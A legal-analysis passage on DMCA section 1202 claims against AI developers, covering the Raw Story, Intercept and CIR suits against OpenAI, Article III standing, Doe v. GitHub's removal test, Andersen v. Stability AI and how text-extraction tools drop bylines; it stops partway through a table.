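# Section 1202 of the DMCA as a claim against AI training: the Loevy &amp; Loevy news cases compared with Doe v. GitHub and others

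## What does section 1202 forbid, and why did news publishers sue under it?

Congress passed section 1202 of the US copyright statute in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It forbids anyone to remove a work's copyright management information (CMI), such as its title, author's name or copyright notice, when there is reason to know that this will help somebody infringe copyright or hide an infringement. Levi and Broitman, in *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases*, trace the law partly to the slow internet of the late 1990s, when people often dropped CMI from files to save bandwidth. Congress wanted to keep this information because it shows who made and owns a work and makes it easier to track uses and arrange licences.

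About 25 years later, lawyers began to use the section against AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Publishers say their articles were copied into those collections without the bylines. In February 2024 Loevy & Loevy, a civil rights firm from Chicago, filed two suits against OpenAI, one for the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet and one for The Intercept. Both suits relied on section 1202 alone. The firm filed a third suit, for the Center for Investigative Reporting, in June.

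### What a plaintiff has to prove

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines copyright management information (CMI) to include a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the contents of its copyright notice, its terms of use, and any numbers, symbols or links that point to these. The information counts as CMI only if it is conveyed with copies of the work. On a news page, CMI would normally mean the headline, the byline, the copyright line and the link to the site's terms.

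Section 1202(b)(1) is the ban on removal. A plaintiff who sues under it has to show that:

1. the work carried CMI;
2. the defendant removed or altered it;
3. neither the copyright owner nor the law had authorised this;
4. the defendant did it intentionally; and
5. the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" a copyright infringement.

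A plaintiff must therefore prove both that the removal was intentional and that the defendant had reasonable grounds to know it would aid or conceal infringement. Lawyers call this requirement double scienter, from the legal term for guilty knowledge. If a magazine moves its archive to new software and a bug wipes out the bylines, there is no claim, even if piracy follows, because nobody intended the removal. If an editor deliberately crops the photographer's credit out of a licensed picture for an internal slide deck, the removal is intentional, but the photographer would still have to explain why the editor should have expected it to lead to infringement.

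Under section 1202(b)(3), the plaintiff must show that the defendant distributed works or copies of works, that someone had removed or altered their CMI without authority, and that the defendant knew this. The requirement of reasonable grounds to know that infringement will follow applies here too. A company that strips bylines and keeps the files on its own servers may violate section 1202(b)(1), but it does not violate section 1202(b)(3) because it has distributed nothing. Someone else may have removed the CMI, so a company can violate section 1202(b)(3) by receiving stripped files and sending them on.

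### Stripped going in, or missing coming out

CMI can go missing at two points in the life of an AI system, and the lawsuits differ over which one they attack.

On the input theory, the developer removes CMI while preparing works for training. For example, a developer might copy a Raw Story investigation that has a headline, a byline and a copyright line, but save only the paragraphs of the story to a training set. This usually happens through text extraction, in which a program keeps the readable article and discards everything else. On the output theory, the model removes CMI when it produces something that resembles a work but lacks the work's CMI. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* make this kind of complaint about Copilot, a coding assistant. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026), they allege that GitHub and OpenAI failed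 to give proper attribution when Copilot generated code.

The Loevy & Loevy suits start from the input theory and use outputs to support it. Raw Story and AlterNet's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that OpenAI removed copyright information when it built its training sets. The two sites also allege regurgitation, meaning that ChatGPT at least sometimes reproduces news articles verbatim or nearly so, with no author, title or copyright information. They use this to argue that OpenAI had reason to expect infringement. They reason that ChatGPT could not learn bylines missing from its training data, and that its users would share text they might not have shared had they seen a copyright notice.

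Each theory has an obvious weakness. Under the input theory, the stripped copy may sit in a data centre where no reader ever sees it. Readers do see the text under the output theory, but Levi and Broitman point out that models do not typically generate identical copies of works.

### The registration problem

The usual remedy for unlicensed copying is an infringement suit, and The New York Times had filed one against OpenAI in December 2023. Most small online publishers could not do the same. Copyright exists without registration, but an owner generally has to register a work with the U.S. Copyright Office before suing for infringement. A suit under section 1202 does not require registration. The statute lets "any person injured by a violation" sue, though it leaves open what counts as an injury.

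A publisher could register a month of print newspaper issues with one filing and one fee, but news websites were much harder to register. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged in *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024), the notice that proposed a remedy, that the publisher of a frequently changing news site had to submit a separate application, deposit and fee for each update. The group options available at the time suited newsrooms poorly. One let an applicant register up to fifty blog entries or other short online pieces together, but only if the same individual had written them all, and a newsroom has many writers.

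Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024) lists the price of one standard electronic registration as $65. Raw Story and AlterNet have together published more than 400,000 articles, so registering them one at a time would have cost about $26 million. David Bralow, The Intercept's general counsel, told Nieman Lab that the lack of an easy way to register online news was "an incredible failing".

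The Copyright Office opened such a route on 22 July 2024, five months after the first two Loevy & Loevy suits. Its final rule of the same title (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024) lets a publisher register a calendar month of updates to a news website in one filing, including the individual articles that it fully owns. At first the rule covered only sites with "a broad range of news on all subjects and activities". The Authors Guild objected that this would exclude specialised publications such as political news sites, a description that fits Raw Story and AlterNet fairly well. On 13 August 2026, the Office changed the definition so that a site need only report on a variety of subjects (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026).

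The registration argument for section 1202 is therefore much weaker for articles published today than it was in February 2024, but it still matters for the older material in the training sets. Nieman Lab's *Core copyright violation claim moves ahead in The Intercept’s lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024) concluded that the new rule came too late for most digital publishers that wanted to sue over ChatGPT's training.

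### Fair use and the money

Section 1202 also seemed to offer publishers a way around fair use, the US doctrine under which some unlicensed copying is not infringement. Fair use is central to OpenAI's defence of its training practices, and litigating it is slow and expensive. A publisher suing over CMI does not have to plead that training itself infringes its copyright. But the removal of CMI must aid or conceal *an infringement*, so a defendant can still raise fair use to argue that there was none.

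The available damages are another reason to sue under section 1202. A successful plaintiff can choose between its actual losses plus the violator's profits and statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, which require no proof of the amount lost. The court can also award attorney's fees. That helps a firm willing to work on contingency, taking its payment from any winnings. Matthew Topic, the Loevy & Loevy partner who leads the cases, would not discuss the fee terms in the OpenAI suits with Nieman Lab, but said that the firm was used to working on contingency and that many of his clients could not pay up front.

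The sums get large very quickly. If each of Raw Story and AlterNet's roughly 400,000 published articles counted as one violation, the statutory minimum would be:

400,000 × $2,500 = $1,000,000,000

At the maximum rate, the total would be $10 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, because the number of violations would be in dispute. The 400,000 articles are everything the two sites have published, while their complaint places only "thousands" of them in OpenAI's training sets. At the minimum rate, every thousand violations would come to $2.5 million. Nieman Lab found a higher number in OpenAI's published breakdown of WebText, a training set built from links on Reddit and used for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The two sites accounted for more than 56,000 entries, which would come to at least $140 million if each entry were a violation.

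It is also unclear what counts as one violation. Congress set damages for section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". For section 1202 it wrote only "each violation". A publisher could argue that each article is a violation, or that there is a new violation each time the same article is added to another training set. OpenAI could answer that building a training set without CMI was a single act, which would limit damages to $25,000 per set. A court may also reduce or cancel the award if the violator proves that it was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law.

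It should at least be possible to determine the number of articles. According to Raw Story and AlterNet's *Notice of Motion* (2025), OpenAI has handed over copies of their works as they appear in its training sets.

### The three Loevy & Loevy cases

Raw Story and AlterNet, two progressive political news sites, sued on 28 February 2024 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. They named only OpenAI and its related companies as defendants and brought a single count under section 1202(b)(1). The case went to Judge Colleen McMahon.

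The Intercept, a nonprofit investigative outlet, sued in the same court on the same day, and its case went to Judge Jed Rakoff. The Intercept's *Complaint* (2024) repeats much of Raw Story's word for word but adds Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and supplier of data centres, as a defendant and brings counts under both section 1202(b)(1) and section 1202(b)(3) against each company. The section 1202(b)(3) counts rest on the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft shared stripped copies of the articles with each other while developing ChatGPT.

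The Center for Investigative Reporting, which produces *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York on 27 June 2024. The contents list in HackerNoon's *Center for Investigative Reporting Sues OpenAI in New York Federal Court* shows counts for direct and contributory copyright infringement as well as the two section 1202 claims. The Center could plead infringement because it had registered its copyright, which it said when it sued it had done for nearly fifty years. Its case was before Judge Sidney Stein, who already had the Times suit.

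Loevy & Loevy represents the plaintiffs in all three cases. Raw Story, AlterNet, The Intercept and the Center each state this in the first paragraph of their complaints. HackerNoon's *The Center for Investigative Reporting Claims OpenAI Exploited Its Work Without Permission* reproduces the opening paragraphs of the Center's complaint.

None of the publishers in the February suits had seen OpenAI's training data when they filed. OpenAI has kept the contents secret since GPT-4, so the publishers relied on what it had disclosed about earlier models. Outside researchers had used those disclosures to build approximations of WebText and of OpenAI's version of Common Crawl, a scrape of much of the internet. With help from a data scientist on their lawyers' staff, the publishers found thousands of their articles in these approximations without the CMI, and inferred that OpenAI had removed it from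 the originals. The approximations are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI did.

In December 2024, OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can gather related suits from different districts before one judge, to send twelve copyright suits to Northern California. Nearly all the plaintiffs objected to centralisation. In its *Transfer Order* (2025), issued on 3 April, the panel centralised the suits, reasoning that they would all need much the same evidence about how OpenAI trained its models. It chose New York, where eight of the twelve were already pending, six of them before Stein. The Raw Story and Intercept suits then moved to Stein from other judges in the same district.

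The cases are joined only for the stages before trial, and each publisher keeps its own claims. The panel called Raw Story and The Intercept the "DMCA" cases and grouped the Center with the Times and the *Daily News* as "News" cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Stein named Topic among the lead and co-lead counsel.

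One of OpenAI's arguments for a single judge was that McMahon and Rakoff had disagreed about whether the publishers had standing to sue, even though the same lawyers had filed near-identical complaints in both cases. The dispute continued after the transfer and reached the federal appeals court in New York, which reopened the Raw Story case on 4 December 2026, according to *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026).

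## Is a publisher injured when its bylines are stripped from training data?

Under Article III of the US Constitution, a plaintiff can sue in federal court only if they have suffered or face a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. This requirement, called Article III standing, is separate from whether the defendant broke the law. A company can violate a statute and still escape a federal suit if the violation hurt nobody.

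A publisher that cannot show a concrete injury cannot enforce section 1202 in any court, however deliberately a developer stripped its bylines. Article III requires such an injury for standing in federal court, and only federal courts can hear claims that arise under the copyright statutes. In many other areas of law, a plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court can try a state court, because Article III does not bind the states.

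### The test in TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011, a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau that produced the report, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, under a law that requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate.

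In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that most of these people had no standing to bring that claim. The 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses could recover damages. For the other 6,332, the misleading alert had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the Court compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

Congress can create a new legal right and let people sue over it. But under *TransUnion*, a violation supports a federal suit only if the harm has a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. The match need not be exact. A court looks for an older kind of lawsuit that dealt with much the same harm, called a historical or common-law analogue. For Ramirez the analogue was defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim see the false statement.

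The plaintiff also needs separate standing for each remedy. A substantial risk of future harm can justify an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), but usually not damages if the harm never occurs.

Whether the publisher is injured depends heavily on which older wrong the removal of CMI most resembles. If the right comparison is defamation, a stripped article in a training set looks a lot like the defamatory letter in the drawer. Copyright infringement, however, does not require an audience. Someone who photocopies a whole novel and locks the copy in a safe may well have infringed the author's copyright.

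### Judge McMahon dismisses Raw Story's case

Raw Story and AlterNet argued that section 1202, like a copyright holder's rights to copy and adapt a work, lets the owner decide how later versions may differ from the published one, and that interference with property has always been an injury in itself. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* on 7 November 2024 and granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss, a request to end a case because the complaint, even if true, is legally insufficient.

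On damages, she reasoned that other parts of the Copyright Act, not section 1202, give owners control over later versions of their work. OpenAI could reproduce every Raw Story article in full without violating section 1202 if it kept the CMI intact. She also cited a 1998 congressional report that describes the law's purpose as preventing "fraud and misinformation" in the electronic marketplace and meeting US treaty obligations. In her view, Congress was not trying to guard against injuries to property.

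McMahon was also not convinced that removal alone, without dissemination, had any historical analogue. The publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT ever gave anyone a stripped copy of one of their articles in response to a specific query, or alleged any other adverse effect. She thought their argument amounted to the *TransUnion* dissent's position that breaching a duty owed to a particular person is injury enough.

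The publishers also wanted an injunction that would make OpenAI delete the stripped copies. OpenAI conceded that if ChatGPT reproduced the articles without their CMI, the harm would have clear analogues, such as defamation, unfair competition and passing off someone else's work as one's own. The parties disputed only how likely this was. McMahon thought it "remote", because ChatGPT draws on so much text from so many sources. She did not think the publishers' statistics on plagiarism by an earlier version showed a substantial risk that the current version would plagiarise one of their articles.

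This is probably the weakest part of her opinion. The size of a training set is a poor guide to regurgitation, because models are most likely to memorise passages that appear in the data many times, and popular news stories are widely copied online. But the publishers had to plead facts about their own articles, and they had few such facts to offer.

McMahon wrote that the publishers' real grievance was OpenAI's use of their articles to develop ChatGPT without paying them, not the absence of CMI from the training sets. She found that section 1202(b)(1) did not cover that harm, but left open whether another statute might. In his commentary *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, the law professor Dennis Crouch (2024) counted claims under the section among the weakest copyright claims against AI.

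The judge allowed the publishers to ask again to amend their complaint if they attached the new version and explained why it would not be futile. She was sceptical that they could allege a suitable injury, but was prepared to consider an amended request for an injunction.

### Judge Rakoff goes the other way

Later the same month, in the same courthouse, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed The Intercept's section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI to proceed. He published his reasons on 20 February 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), a case summary by a law firm unconnected with Loevy & Loevy, he accepted the comparison with property that McMahon had rejected. The right to keep CMI attached was fairly new, but he thought it served "the same incentives to create that justify traditional copyright", so a violation caused the same kind of harm courts had long recognised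 in copyright suits.

*Judge Rakoff's long-awaited decision allowing DMCA 1202(b)(1) claim to proceed* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes it as curious that Rakoff never mentioned McMahon's ruling. Rakoff did not have to follow that ruling, because one district judge's decision does not bind another.

Rakoff's view has some merit. *TransUnion* requires a harm closely related to one that courts have traditionally recognized, and section 1202(b)(1) applies only when the removal of CMI will aid or conceal a copyright infringement. That ties the section more closely to copyright than McMahon allowed. However, the argument from incentives could be too broad. Congress writes many rules to encourage authors, and if breaking any of them counted as a copyright-like injury, the requirement of concrete harm would exclude very few claims in this area.

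### Why Judge Stein left Raw Story out

At McMahon's invitation, Raw Story and AlterNet proposed an amended complaint. In a January 2025 reply brief, Raw Story (2025) accused OpenAI of confusing the publishers' new theory of standing with the one the court had rejected, and pointed out that Rakoff had upheld a largely identical complaint. McMahon still refused to let them amend. The case then moved to Judge Sidney Stein along with the other suits against OpenAI.

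In April 2025, Stein ruled that the other news publishers had standing (Southern District of New York, 2025). He found a concrete injury and a causal link to OpenAI's conduct, and he found that the publishers met the DMCA's own requirement that a plaintiff be a "person injured by a violation". The ruling covered the Center for Investigative Reporting, the *Daily News* plaintiffs and The New York Times, although Stein dismissed the Times's section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI for a reason unrelated to standing.

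That left Raw Story and AlterNet as the only plaintiffs in the consolidated litigation whose claims a judge had dismissed for lack of standing. That month, they asked Stein to reconsider the dismissal and let them amend their complaint to match the claims he had just upheld. They noted that OpenAI had asked for a single judge to get consistent rulings.

Stein refused to reconsider on 18 June, explaining, according to Law360, that the publishers could appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The refusal looks odd given his April opinion, but courts generally grant reconsideration only for a change in the law, new evidence or a clear error, not because a new judge is more sympathetic. Stein was now overseeing a group of very similar claims, and his refusal meant that only Raw Story and AlterNet could not pursue theirs.

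### The appeal

The publishers appealed in July 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, they first asked the court whether the harm they alleged was close enough to a historical injury. If it was not, they asked whether they were entitled to discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, on whether OpenAI had disseminated their articles. The second question was a sensible fallback because OpenAI had already conceded that releasing stripped articles would be a recognised kind of harm, and only OpenAI knew where the articles had gone.

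OpenAI's *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) defended McMahon's conclusion that the publishers had alleged no concrete injury. OpenAI's case was strongest if injury required somebody to see a stripped article, while the publishers' case was strongest if the injury had already happened inside OpenAI, when it processed the articles for training.

At the hearing on 18 March 2026, the judges pressed OpenAI on this question. Keller (2026), in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*, reported that one judge expressed surprise when OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether its system had duplicated the articles while allegedly removing their CMI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World described all three judges, Richard Wesley, Dennis Jacobs and Eunice Lee, as sceptical of OpenAI.

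On 4 December 2026 the court ruled two to one for the publishers, with Wesley writing for the majority. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the publishers had standing because they had plausibly alleged that the process of removing the CMI itself involved making unauthorised copies of their articles. This process is text extraction. Raw Story (2026), in its own report of the ruling, said the court treated this copying as a traditionally recognised form of copyright infringement.

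The majority left "for another day" whether removing CMI is an injury in itself, and instead found a more familiar injury in the way the removal allegedly took place. So it neither fully adopted Rakoff's position nor rejected McMahon's view that removal alone has no historical analogue. McMahon's 2024 opinion does not discuss copies made during the removal, which helps explain why the remedy was a new complaint. The court vacated her judgment, held that she should have let the publishers amend, and sent the case back "with directions to grant leave to amend the complaint".

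### Was the copying caused by the removal?

Jacobs dissented. He argued that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if OpenAI had left the CMI attached.

This objection is serious because a plaintiff's injury has to come from the conduct it is suing over, and Raw Story and AlterNet are suing over the removal of CMI. If OpenAI had preserved every byline and copyright notice, it would still have copied the articles, trained ChatGPT on them and paid nothing. The publishers would be no better off, except that their names would be in a training set that nobody outside the company reads. McMahon had made much the same point when she said that their real complaint was about unpaid use.

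The best answer is that OpenAI may have removed the CMI and copied the article in a single act. Text extraction leaves the publisher's web page unchanged. If the program writes the body of the article to a new file, that file is a copy OpenAI made in the course of removing the CMI. Jacobs could reply that OpenAI would otherwise have made a different copy, with the byline included. But the fact that a defendant could have caused similar harm in another way does not normally mean that it caused no harm.

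The majority's view seems reasonable at this stage, when a court has to assume that the publishers' factual allegations are true, but it produces a strange result. The injury that gives the publishers standing is unauthorised copying, which section 1202 does not forbid. The Copyright Act does forbid it, but the owner of an unregistered article generally cannot sue over it. Section 1202 now lets that owner sue in federal court over the same injury if the defendant also stripped the CMI.

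The ruling is also narrower than it may look. A newspaper might license its archive to an AI company, allowing unlimited copying but not the removal of reporters' names. If the company removed the names anyway, none of the copies would be unauthorised in the ordinary sense. The majority's reasoning might therefore not help the newspaper, which would need a court to answer the question that Wesley left open.

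OpenAI can challenge standing again later. A plaintiff can rely on allegations at the start of a case, but needs evidence of injury by summary judgment, when a court can rule without a trial if the important facts are not really in dispute. The publishers will then need to show how OpenAI's extraction process worked and whether it made new copies. The Second Circuit could find standing without deciding whether any such copying was fair use.

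### The Ninth Circuit looked at outputs

Eleven weeks earlier, the federal appeals court for the western states had also found standing under section 1202, but on different grounds. Writing for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) concluded that the programmers suing over Copilot had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The risk was that Copilot and Codex, a related OpenAI model, would reproduce their code without attribution.

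In May 2023, the trial judge, Jon Tigar, had let the programmers seek an injunction, partly because GitHub's own research had found that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions contained longer snippets matching its training data. He did not let them seek damages for this injury, because none of their examples of copied code was their own. Three of the five programmers later added examples of their own code, and Tigar then let them seek damages too.

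McMahon had considered the same question about ChatGPT and found no substantial risk that it would reproduce work without its copyright information. The rulings may differ more because of the evidence than the law. The programmers could cite GitHub's own figure for the product they were suing over, while Raw Story and AlterNet had third-party figures for an older version of ChatGPT. The programmers had standing, but their claim still failed because Miller held that Copilot and Codex had not removed anything.

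The two appeals courts do not contradict each other, but the Second Circuit's approach is much more useful to a news publisher. It does not require the publisher to predict what a chatbot will write, or to find an instance of the chatbot reproducing one of the publisher's stories. Because the alleged copying has already happened, the publisher can ask for damages as well as an injunction.

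## Does an AI developer or its model "remove" anything?

Section 1202(b)(1) applies only to someone who removes or alters CMI. If a chatbot writes a paragraph that closely matches a newspaper story but appears without the reporter's byline, it is not clear that anyone removed the byline. Most of the case law on this question comes from disputes over AI output, the most important of which is *Doe v. GitHub*.

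### The programmers' case against Copilot

GitHub is the world's largest host of open-source software, which programmers publish for others to use and modify, usually under a licence with conditions. Miller explained in the Ninth Circuit's opinion that one of the most common conditions is that any copy must include the licence itself, with the author's name and copyright notice. The licence header at the top of a file is therefore CMI, much like the byline on a news story.

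In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot reproduced licensed code without these notices. Unlike other plaintiffs suing AI companies, they did not allege copyright infringement, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* notes. Their main claims were under section 1202 and for breach of the licences.

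The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* alleged that Copilot had once reproduced some copyright notices and that its makers had then altered it to stop this. In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar found they had properly alleged that Copilot was intentionally designed to remove CMI from its output, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), a law firm's summary. He initially let the claims under sections 1202(b)(1) and 1202(b)(3) continue.

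The programmers then amended their complaint to say that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy, but that "even more often it is a modification", an admission useful to the defendants. The modifications included both near-identical copies with meaningless differences and versions that recreated the same algorithm (*Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc*, N.D. Cal. 2024). Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims in January 2024. He did so because the snippets were not identical to the programmers' software and so were not copies of it, according to a law professor's summary in lecture slides (Contreras, 2026).

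Tigar gave the programmers another chance, but on 24 June 2024 he dismissed their Section 1202 claims with prejudice, so they could not bring them again. He noted that they had not identified a "single example" of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. The programmers had also cited a study of how AI models memorise their training data. This helped them little because the study found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorised code unless prompted with long excerpts closely resembling that data. Their claims for breach of the open-source licences survived.

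### Where the identicality requirement came from

Tigar was applying the identicality requirement, under which section 1202(b) covers only identical copies of a work from which CMI is missing. The word "identical" does not appear in the section, but some trial courts inferred the requirement from the idea of removal, because you can only remove a name from something that already has it.

One of the main precedents is *Kirk Kara Corp. v. Western Stone & Metal Corp.* (2020), in which a jewellery designer sued a retailer over engagement rings that resembled its own but lacked its engraved CMI. The federal court in Los Angeles dismissed the section 1202(b) claim. The rings might be substantially similar, which can be enough for copyright infringement, but the retailer had not made identical copies of the designer's rings and then removed the engravings.

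This makes good sense for rings. If a jeweller studies a competitor's design and makes a similar one from scratch, there is no moment at which the jeweller removes an engraving. It works less well for code, where a copy can differ from the original in ways that hardly matter. Suppose a programmer publishes this function:

```
# Copyright 2019 J. Okafor. MIT License.
def total(prices, tax):
    return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)
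```

and Copilot offers another user this one:

```
def total(items, rate):
    return sum(items) * (1 + rate)
```

The two versions do the same job in the same way and differ only in their variable names. Under the identicality requirement, that difference defeats the claim. A function this short would probably not qualify for copyright, but the result would be the same for 200 lines of code changed in this way. This is why it did not help the programmers to show that Copilot had produced what their complaint called "essentially verbatim" copies of their code.

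Other trial courts had refused to read the requirement into the statute. In September 2024, Tigar acknowledged the disagreement and certified the question so that the programmers could appeal before the rest of their case was over. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Takes up Key Issue in OpenAI Coding Copyright Case* (2024) reported that the Ninth Circuit agreed in December to hear the appeal.

### Should a trivial edit defeat the claim?

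The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and other publishers' groups supported the programmers on appeal. Their main objection was that trivial edits would defeat the statute. A pirate could delete the author's name from an e-book, change one word and escape section 1202. Because software can make such changes automatically to millions of works, requiring copies to be identical would reward the people best equipped to evade the statute. The requirement also conflicts with the rest of copyright law, under which changing a few words has never excused infringement.

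Technology companies and some digital-rights groups worried about the opposite problem: if a work can violate section 1202(b) simply by resembling an earlier one and not naming its author, much ordinary borrowing becomes risky. The technology industry groups Chamber of Progress and CCIA (2025) warned the Ninth Circuit that dropping the requirement would turn the section into a "dangerous super-copyright". A web developer who learns a technique from someone else's code and later writes something similar could face a claim for at least $2,500, even if the original author never registered the code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, also filed a brief against the programmers' position. In an EFF post, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) described the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into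 a new source of copyright liability.

These warnings are somewhat overstated. A plaintiff would still have to prove double scienter, and a developer who half-remembers a technique is unlikely to have intentionally removed anyone's name. But courts often leave questions about a defendant's state of mind until both sides have exchanged evidence, and the threat of statutory damages could push many defendants to settle before then.

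Bersh (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* note, defends the requirement specifically for language models. Requiring outputs to match the training data exactly would limit liability to cases where the removal is clear and the developer could technically have avoided it. Bersh compares this with the allowances Congress made for broadcasters when transmitting CMI is technically infeasible or would cause financial hardship. The practical point is good, since a developer can check outputs for exact matches much more easily than for resemblance. The weakness is that a developer could also comply by making its model paraphrase slightly, which would do nothing for the author.

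Each side is right to criticize the other's rule. Requiring identical copies lets defendants who obviously removed copyright management information escape liability, while requiring only similarity makes people liable who removed nothing. Both rules go wrong because they depend on how closely two works resemble each other rather than on what the defendant did.

### The Ninth Circuit asks a different question

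On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit unanimously affirmed Tigar's dismissal. The programmers' complaint described Copilot as a model that finds statistical patterns in code and uses them to predict the most likely completion of a prompt. Miller reasoned from that description that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the CMI, rather than deleting the header from an existing file, so there is nothing to remove.

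The court had taken the appeal to decide whether section 1202(b) contains an identicality requirement, but it largely bypassed the question. The defendants had encouraged this by arguing that the programmers were attacking a straw man and that the section instead requires removal from an existing work. The opinion requires plaintiffs to allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks CMI is not enough without facts showing that the CMI was removed or altered.

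CCIA welcomed the ruling as adopting its position. But CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) also reports that the court did not automatically exempt substantially similar works, and that it accepted similarity as possible circumstantial evidence of removal. A strict identicality requirement would not allow that, so the better reading is that the Ninth Circuit replaced the requirement with a test of removal.

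The Ninth Circuit's new test helps some plaintiffs and hurts others. If a website copies a photograph, crops out the photographer's credit and brightens the colours, the result is not identical to the original, but the website has clearly removed CMI from a copy. A strict identicality requirement could defeat that claim, while the new test should not. But if Copilot reproduces 200 lines of code exactly, without the licence, the output would satisfy the identicality requirement, yet the programmers lost even though they alleged that Copilot sometimes produced identical copies.

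Calling a verbatim output a "new work" is a little odd. A pianist who memorises a song and writes out every note has copied it, and nobody would normally call the manuscript a new composition. The result can still be right even if the label fits poorly. A pianist who leaves the composer's name off the manuscript has failed to give credit, but section 1202(b)(1) only forbids removing it.

A filter might be a harder case. If a model generated a function with its copyright notice, and a second program deleted the notice before the user saw it, the developer would have removed an existing notice. The programmers alleged something close to this, that Copilot's makers had altered it to stop producing notices. But a model that has learned not to generate a notice is different from a program that deletes one, and the complaint did not persuade the court that Copilot removed anything.

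### The argument the court did not hear

The programmers also tried to argue that the defendants had removed CMI from their code before training. *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that their opening brief made this argument as a fallback, saying that even if identicality was required, the exact copies used in training would satisfy it. At the February 2026 hearing, their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, told the judges that GitHub's own repositories held the evidence, including code that had gone into Copilot without its CMI, according to Courthouse News.

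The court refused to consider this input theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly in time. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that they had not sufficiently put the court on notice that they wanted to pursue it. The theory may be sound, and another plaintiff who pleads it clearly from the start can still make it, in California or anywhere else.

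### The artists in Andersen v. Stability AI

The identicality requirement was an even bigger problem for artists. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Midjourney, DeviantArt and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. They alleged that the companies had copied billions of images for training and had violated section 1202, among many other claims. But their first complaint conceded that the image produced in response to a particular prompt was unlikely to closely match any specific training image.

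Judge William Orrick dismissed the section 1202 claims in October 2023 and told the artists to identify which CMI was missing from their works. They amended their complaint, and in August 2024 he dismissed the claims with prejudice, agreeing with Tigar that section 1202(b) required identical copies. The artists' main copyright infringement claims went forward.

The artists did not have to repeat the dismissed claims in later complaints to preserve them for appeal, because Ninth Circuit precedent normally lets a plaintiff challenge a dismissal with prejudice after final judgment. An appeal is therefore their most likely way to revive the claims, but *GitHub* has made that difficult. They could argue that Orrick relied on an identicality requirement that the Ninth Circuit has since declined to adopt. They would then have to show that someone removed CMI from copies of their works, and a picture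 that merely resembles an artist's work does not show that.

An input theory may also be harder to establish for images than for text. A painter's signature is part of the picture, so it goes into the training set unless someone crops it out. Stable Diffusion has produced images with garbled versions of the Getty Images watermark, which suggests that it was trained on pictures that still had the watermark. A news article's byline and copyright notice, by contrast, usually sit outside the article text, where a program can easily leave them out.

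### What happens to a news page

The code of a news web page divides it into parts, and a developer who wants clean prose for training needs only the part containing the article's body text. The publishers' complaints name two programs that OpenAI used for this kind of extraction, Dragnet and Newspaper. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 lists both as the tools it used to extract text for its WebText dataset.

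Dragnet splits a page into blocks and predicts whether each block belongs to the main content, using features such as the amount of text in the block, the proportion of that text made up of links, and the labels in the page's code. It tends to keep long paragraphs with few links and drop menus and footers. Newspaper also extracts the main text, but it can store the title and the authors in separate fields, so a developer who saves only the text field loses both.

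For the *Courier* story, the typical result would be:

| Part of the page | Content | CMI? | Dragnet | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title field | City hid lead tests for two years | Yes | Usually discarded | Stored in a separate field |
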